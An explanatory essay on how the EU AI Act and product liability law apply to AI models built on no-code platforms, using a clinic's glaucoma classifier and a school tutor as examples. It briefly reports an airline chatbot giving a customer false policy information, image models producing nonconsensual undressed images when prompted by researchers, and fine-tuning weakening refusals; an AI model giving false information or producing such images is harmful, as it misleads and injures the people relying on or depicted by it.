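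The clinic could meet several duties under either law without any expertise in machine learning. It can write down which camera and which patients the model is for, have a doctor look at every photograph the model judges, and keep a record of the model's mistakes. It knows which patient each photograph came from, so it can keep each patient's photographs together when it splits the data. It would probably need help to prove that the model is accurate enough and secure against attack.

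### A school with a fine-tuned tutor

A school that fine-tunes an open model into a homework tutor is the provider of the tutor, because it developed an AI system and put it into service under its own name. Its fine-tuning falls far short of what would also make it the provider of the model.

Whether the tutor is high-risk depends on what the school uses it for. It is high-risk if it marks exams, but not if it only explains fractions. The Act's list of high-risk uses also includes evaluating what students have learned, even when the result only guides their further learning, so a tutor that scores each answer and picks the next lesson might qualify. A teacher would probably see this as a convenience, not an official assessment. The school can avoid most of the uncertainty by deciding in advance, and recording, that the tutor will not grade anyone.

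Three duties already apply in December 2026. The school must make sure students know they are talking to an AI, which it can do with one sentence at the top of the chat. It must support its staff's AI literacy, and a short meeting about the tutor's typical mistakes would be a reasonable start. It must also make sure software can recognise the tutor's text as AI-generated. The school can't do this by itself, so the makers of the tools would have to build it in.

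Meeting all of these duties would not show the school that the tutor has stopped refusing harmful requests. The school could find out by sending the tutor ten varied harmful requests, but the rules for ordinary systems don't require this.

From December 2027, a new AI exam marker would bring much heavier duties, including risk management, data quality checks, technical documentation and human oversight. Teachers could provide the oversight by reading the answers themselves before confirming a grade. The Act lets small and medium-sized companies use a simplified documentation form, but a state school probably doesn't count as a company, so it may have to complete the full version.

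### A hobbyist who shares a model

A hobbyist who fine-tunes a chatbot at home and uploads the weights to Hugging Face has almost no duties under the Act. The fine-tuning is far too small to make them a model provider. A model also counts as placed on the market only if it is supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", which can include giving it away but probably doesn't include a hobby. Someone who shares models to attract paying clients would find it harder to argue that they aren't acting commercially.

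In the unlikely event that a hobbyist passed the one-third threshold, they would have to document only the changes and the new training data. An open licence can remove much of that duty, but the hobbyist would still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. Hobbyists can help most by voluntarily naming the original model on the model card, describing the data, and reporting how many harmful requests the model refused before and after training. A school that later downloads the model could then see what it was built from and how training changed its refusals.

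Image models are different because of a ban that took effect on December 2, 2026. It applies to anyone who places on the market or puts into service a system intended to make sexual images of real people without their consent. It also applies if the system lacks reasonable safeguards and foreseeably and repeatably produces such images without major technical changes. The obvious concern is the seven image-editing models that generated images of a person undressed when AI Forensics prompted them to.

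The amending law lists refusal training as one possible safeguard, and what a provider must do about reported misuse depends partly on whether the model was released as open source. A person who fine-tunes an image model, accidentally weakens its refusals and offers it in a paid app could therefore break the law, no matter how little computing power the change took.

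## Who pays when a model built without code causes harm

Breaking the AI Act can lead to a fine, but the Act gives an injured patient no right to compensation. She has to seek it under other laws, which differ a good deal between Europe and North America.

Suppose an eye clinic in Germany starts using a glaucoma classifier in January 2027. The clinic's manager built it on a hosted no-code platform, which fine-tuned an image model made by a third company. In March, the classifier finds no sign of glaucoma in photographs of a patient's eyes, so nobody refers her to a specialist. Two years later, another doctor discovers her glaucoma, but by then she has lost most of the sight in one eye. She could sue the clinic, the platform or the maker of the base model.

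### Liability without fault in the EU

An injured person's best route is probably the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It covers products that reach the market or go into service after December 8, 2026. (The original text said December 9, but the EU corrected it in May.) The injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless.

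Under the new rules, software counts as a product, whether it runs on the clinic's computer or in the cloud. If the clinic had started using its classifier in November 2026, the 1985 directive would apply, which left unclear whether software was a product. Substantially modifying an old classifier could still bring it under the new rules, because it would then count as a new product.

The clinic counts as a manufacturer even if it never sold the classifier, because the directive's definition includes anyone who develops a product "for their own use". The explanatory notes to the German government's bill (Deutscher Bundestag, *Drucksache 21/4297*) confirm this. The clinic also put the classifier into service by using it in its business. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result under the old directive in *Veedfald* (2001), where Danish public hospitals had made their own fluid for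 flushing donor kidneys and the fluid ruined a kidney. The court held that using the fluid in treatment was enough for product liability, even though nobody had sold it.

A clinic that bought a finished classifier and used it unchanged would not be its manufacturer, so the patient would have to sue the maker or prove that the clinic had been negligent. Building the model without code may be cheaper than buying one, but it exposes the clinic to more liability.

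The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, discrimination or breaches of privacy. People whose records leaked from an app made with Lovable would therefore need to rely on data protection law, and a bank customer denied a loan because of a faulty model would need some other claim.

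### When a missed diagnosis is a defect

A single missed case doesn't prove a defect, because even good classifiers miss some. The one in the real glaucoma study missed 9 percent of cases in its own test. The legal test is whether the product provides the safety the public is entitled to expect. If a product's whole purpose is to prevent harm, a court must also consider any failure to prevent it. The European Union gives smoke alarms as an example, and a screening tool is arguably similar.

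Suppose the classifier finds only 60 percent of cases because the clinic's camera differs from the one used for the training photographs. Out of 100 patients with glaucoma, it misses 40, while a sound model would miss 9. If those 9 are among the 40, the defect explains the other 31, so there is a 77.5 percent chance that it explains this patient's missed diagnosis. In general, the chance is

(*s* − *d*) / (1 − *d*)

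where *s* is the share of cases a sound model would find and *d* is the share the defective model finds. If the defective model found 85 percent of cases, the chance would be only 40 percent.

National courts often require a high probability, so even 77.5 percent might not be enough. The directive therefore requires courts to presume some things in the patient's favour.

| What the patient shows | What the court presumes | Example |
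| --- | --- | --- |
| The clinic failed to disclose relevant evidence | A defect | It won't hand over its test results |
| The product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of injury | A defect | The classifier never met the performance requirements of medical device law |
| An obvious malfunction caused the injury | A defect | The classifier calls every photograph healthy |
| The product is defective, and the injury is typical of that defect | A causal link | She lost sight after a classifier with a poor detection rate missed her glaucoma |
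| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or a causal link is likely | Whichever she has shown to be likely | Only an expert could explain the model's error |

The clinic can rebut any of these presumptions. For example, it could run the patient's photographs through several well-tested classifiers. If they all missed her glaucoma too, the defect probably did not change her result.

The second presumption is especially dangerous for people who build medical models on their own. AI used in patient care is typically a regulated medical device, according to Bird & Bird's *Liability of Healthcare AI Providers in the EU*, and a clinic manager may not realise that her classifier is one. The presumption applies only if the broken rule is meant to protect against the injury that occurred, so a missing form probably wouldn't trigger it.

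Once the patient has shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order the clinic to disclose its evidence in a form she can understand. This could include the list of training photographs, how the software split them, and the test results. The clinic may also have to compile new documents. A no-code builder could struggle with this because the platform holds many of the records and may have closed the service by then. The patient has three years to sue from when she learns, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and who is liable. Her right to sue normally expires ten years after the product went into service, or 25 years if the injury is slow to appear, as glaucoma damage can be. The manager should therefore download and keep the test results.

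She can't defend the clinic by saying she has no training in machine learning. A manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific knowledge available at the time, but its own lack of knowledge is not a defense. Researchers have long known that a new camera can ruin a classifier's performance.

### The platform and the maker of the base model

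The patient can also sue the maker of a component whose defect made the whole product defective. A hosted platform supplies at least one part that probably counts as a component, the endpoint that receives photographs and returns predictions. If the endpoint mixed up two patients' results, the platform could hardly avoid liability.

The platform's liability for a badly trained model is less clear. The patient could argue that the platform's software developed the model, since it chose the algorithm, divided the photographs and set the weights. The platform would reply that it only provided a tool. A component maker is also not liable if the defect comes from the design of the finished product or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer. The clinic chose the photographs and the purpose, so this defence would probably work if the new camera caused the problem. It would be weaker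 if the platform's default split had put the same patient's photographs in both the training and test data, so that a bad model got a good score.

The maker of the base model has the strongest defence. A general image model that finds edges and textures isn't defective just because someone trains it badly to find glaucoma. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside its manufacturer's control, and then puts it into service, counts as the manufacturer of the modified product. Where product safety law sets no threshold of its own, a modification is substantial if it does two things:

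- It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee.
- It creates a new hazard, changes the existing one or increases the risk.

Whether a change is a substantial modification under the Product Liability Directive doesn't depend on the amount of computing used. Fine-tuning a chatbot on 500 letters is far below the AI Act's one-third threshold, but it could be a substantial modification under the Directive if it made the chatbot stop refusing dangerous requests. According to Ampovska, little work has explored when a health institution's use of an AI device counts as such a modification.

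A company that sells fine-tuning as a service may find it harder to avoid liability. Under the directive, a modification is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorises or consents to it, and the manufacturer then can't argue that the defect arose after it released the product. A company that runs the training job on its own model has arguably consented. Simply making modification possible is probably not consent, so a company that only publishes a model's weights is in a better position.

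The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If volunteers had published the base model, the patient couldn't sue them under the directive, but the clinic would still be liable for any defect in that model. It is less certain whether the exemption covers open models from large companies, because a free download can still be part of a business. The exemption also describes software that anyone may use, change and share freely, which doesn't fit a licence like Gemma's that forbids certain uses.

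If more than one defendant is liable, the patient can claim the full amount from any of them. This matters most if the clinic is bankrupt. The platform couldn't reduce what it owes her by blaming the clinic's careless testing, but it could later try to recover some of the money from the clinic.

### National laws and the withdrawn proposal

A directive generally has to become national law before one private party can use it against another. In late summer 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished that step, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve countries had draft laws, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known progress.

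Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Germany has since passed the new law, which its parliament approved on October 8 and published on October 27. Austria's consultation ended on November 12, but its government had not sent a bill to parliament by December 4. If the clinic were in Austria and the law came late, the patient might have to argue that a court should interpret the old law in line with the new directive.

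The national laws will also differ somewhat, even though the directive is meant to make them uniform. Finland will not accept the defence that science couldn't have discovered the defect, while Germany keeps it for most products. Finland and Sweden may also make it easier for patients to show that proof is too difficult, but Reed Smith doubts that the directive allows this.

A second EU law, the AI liability directive, would have helped people whose claims depend on fault, such as a patient suing a clinic over a classifier it had bought. The Commission proposed the directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, the European Parliament split over whether to bring it back, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Socialists and Greens want AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish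 centre-right member, argued that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules.

The AI Act doesn't compensate injured people, so it only partly answers the Socialists and Greens. A better argument against a new law is that courts can already handle these cases. MedTech Europe made this argument for the device industry in *Liability challenges in AI medical technologies* (2022), saying that national law and the product liability rules comprehensively covered injuries. The new directive has made the argument more convincing in the glaucoma patient's case, but the directive does little for someone who suffers discrimination or a purely financial loss.

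### The United States and Canada

If the clinic were in the United States, the patient would probably have to prove negligence, meaning that the clinic owed her a duty of care and injured her by breaching it. American courts generally treat clinics as service providers, not product sellers, so strict product liability would rarely apply to a classifier that the clinic made for itself. The position in the EU is almost the opposite.

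A well-known test of negligence comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a runaway barge. A party is careless if it fails to take a precaution with a burden *B* that is smaller than the probability of harm *P* times the size of the loss *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose the clinic screens 1,000 people a year, 20 of whom have glaucoma. A classifier that finds 60 percent of cases would miss about six more of them than one that finds 91 percent. If each of those six missed cases has a 1 in 20 chance of causing a $200,000 loss, the expected harm is about $60,000 a year. A test on 200 photographs from the clinic's own camera might cost $5,000 and would almost certainly reveal such a large drop. These figures are invented, but the test would be worth its cost even if the expected harm were a tenth as large.

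Courts don't apply the formula mechanically, and in medical cases they usually ask what a competent professional would have done. A clinic whose doctors looked at every photograph would be much easier to defend than one that relied on the software alone.

Product liability claims are more promising against companies that supply AI to others. American courts long hesitated to treat software as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the death of her son, who had used a companion chatbot. A federal court in Florida ruled in May 2025 that the app could count as a product in claims about its design. It also let claims against Google continue, partly on the theory that Google had supplied a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided who was liable.

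In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California ruled in 2024 that a job applicant could sue Workday, whose software screened applications for employers. The court reasoned that employers had handed part of their hiring to Workday, which could make the company their agent under discrimination law. Neither *Garcia* nor *Mobley* involved a customer who had trained the model, so a no-code platform could argue that its customer made the important choices.

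Since January 2026, a California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The words "modified" and "used" would cover the clinic.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible in 2024 for false information from its chatbot. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, which the airline's policy didn't allow. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, found that the airline had made a negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars.

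The Moffatt decision doesn't bind other courts, but they could easily apply its reasoning to a clinic whose chatbot gave a patient wrong advice. It doesn't help the clinic recover the damages from its supplier, because Moffatt sued only the airline.

### What the contracts shift to the builder

The patient never agreed to the platform's terms, and under the EU directive no contract can limit what a liable company owes her. Those terms still matter once the clinic has paid her and wants the platform to share the cost.

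The best-known promises that AI companies make to business customers cover intellectual property claims, not physical injuries such as a lost eye. In its 2023 business terms, OpenAI promised to defend customers against claims that its services infringed someone's intellectual property, but it excluded claims that arose from the customer's fine-tuning or training data. Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment also concerns intellectual property, and customers must keep the required safeguards switched on.

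Cloud contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability at what the customer paid over the previous year. Under such a cap, a clinic that spent €500 on training and hosting could recover at most €500 from the vendor towards a €200,000 award against it. Open models come with even less protection, because many use the Apache 2.0 licence, which provides the work "as is" and disclaims liability for damages as far as the law allows.

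Large companies put similar terms in their contracts for finished AI products. JPMorgan makes the client bear the losses its AI agent causes, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). The new directive wouldn't change that, because it doesn't cover lost money.

The directive allows one kind of waiver between businesses. A manufacturer can agree not to seek repayment from a small software company whose software it builds into a product. This is meant to protect small suppliers from large customers. A clinic that uses a giant cloud platform is instead a small customer of a large supplier, and national law will determine how far the platform can enforce its liability cap.

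### Insurance

Insurance could make the clinic's liability bearable, but the clinic's policy may not cover a model it built itself. Malpractice policies cover treatment and product liability policies cover things a business makes, but a home-made classifier doesn't fit neatly into either category. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a notice to German insurance brokers, warns that the new product liability law could leave businesses with gaps in their cover.

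In the United States, Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An insurer that adds one to a clinic's general liability policy could refuse to pay for harm from a fine-tuned chatbot. The glaucoma classifier only sorts photographs, so an exclusion limited to generative AI shouldn't affect it. The manager should ask her insurer in writing about both models and describe who built them and how.

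Insurers could also require some of the checks that no-code builders miss. An insurer might refuse to cover a clinic's classifier until the clinic had tested it on its own patients. This would work only if the insurer knew which tests to ask for, and it has few past claims to learn from.

### Who could prevent the harm most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that liability should often fall on whoever can avoid the harm at the lowest cost. That party has the most reason to prevent the harm if it has to pay for it. For models built without code, who that is depends on what went wrong.

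| Fault | Who can probably prevent it most cheaply |
| --- | --- |
| One patient's photographs are in both the training and test data | The platform, by asking about this when the user uploads them |
| The clinic's camera differs from the one used for training | The clinic, by testing the model on its own photographs |
| A chatbot loses its refusals during hosted fine-tuning | The company that runs the training, by testing the result |
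| The base model was unsafe before anyone adapted it | The maker of the base model |

The main argument for making the clinic that built the model pay is that it decides what the model is for and whether a doctor checks its answers. The platform company receives only files and labels, and may not know that a model will replace an examination. But liability motivates people to prevent only those errors they know about. A manager who has never heard of leakage won't look for it, however large the possible damages, although fear of a lawsuit might persuade her to ask an expert.

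Platforms know about these errors and can spread the cost of a safeguard over many customers. If 2,000 clinics use a platform, a question on the upload screen that costs €200,000 to design and maintain costs €100 per clinic. Liability would give platforms a reason to add such safeguards. It could also lead them to ban medical uses or raise prices, and clinics might then turn to free programs that check nothing. That would reduce safety, but it is a weak argument for exempting platforms that advertise to people without expertise and choose the default settings for them.

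Injured patients would be most likely to get compensation if the makers of base models were always liable, because those companies usually have the most money. But a company that publishes an open model can't see who fine-tunes it or test the results, and if it had to pay for every clinic's mistakes, it might stop publishing models. Makers that host the fine-tuning themselves can't object that they lack oversight, because they can see who uses the service and test the resulting models.

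It would probably be fairest for the clinic to compensate the patient first and then recover a share from the platform if a bad default or a missing check contributed to the harm. The patient would not have to work out which company's software failed, and the platform would still have a reason to improve its software. This would work only if courts stopped large platforms from using their standard terms to cap that share at a few hundred euros.
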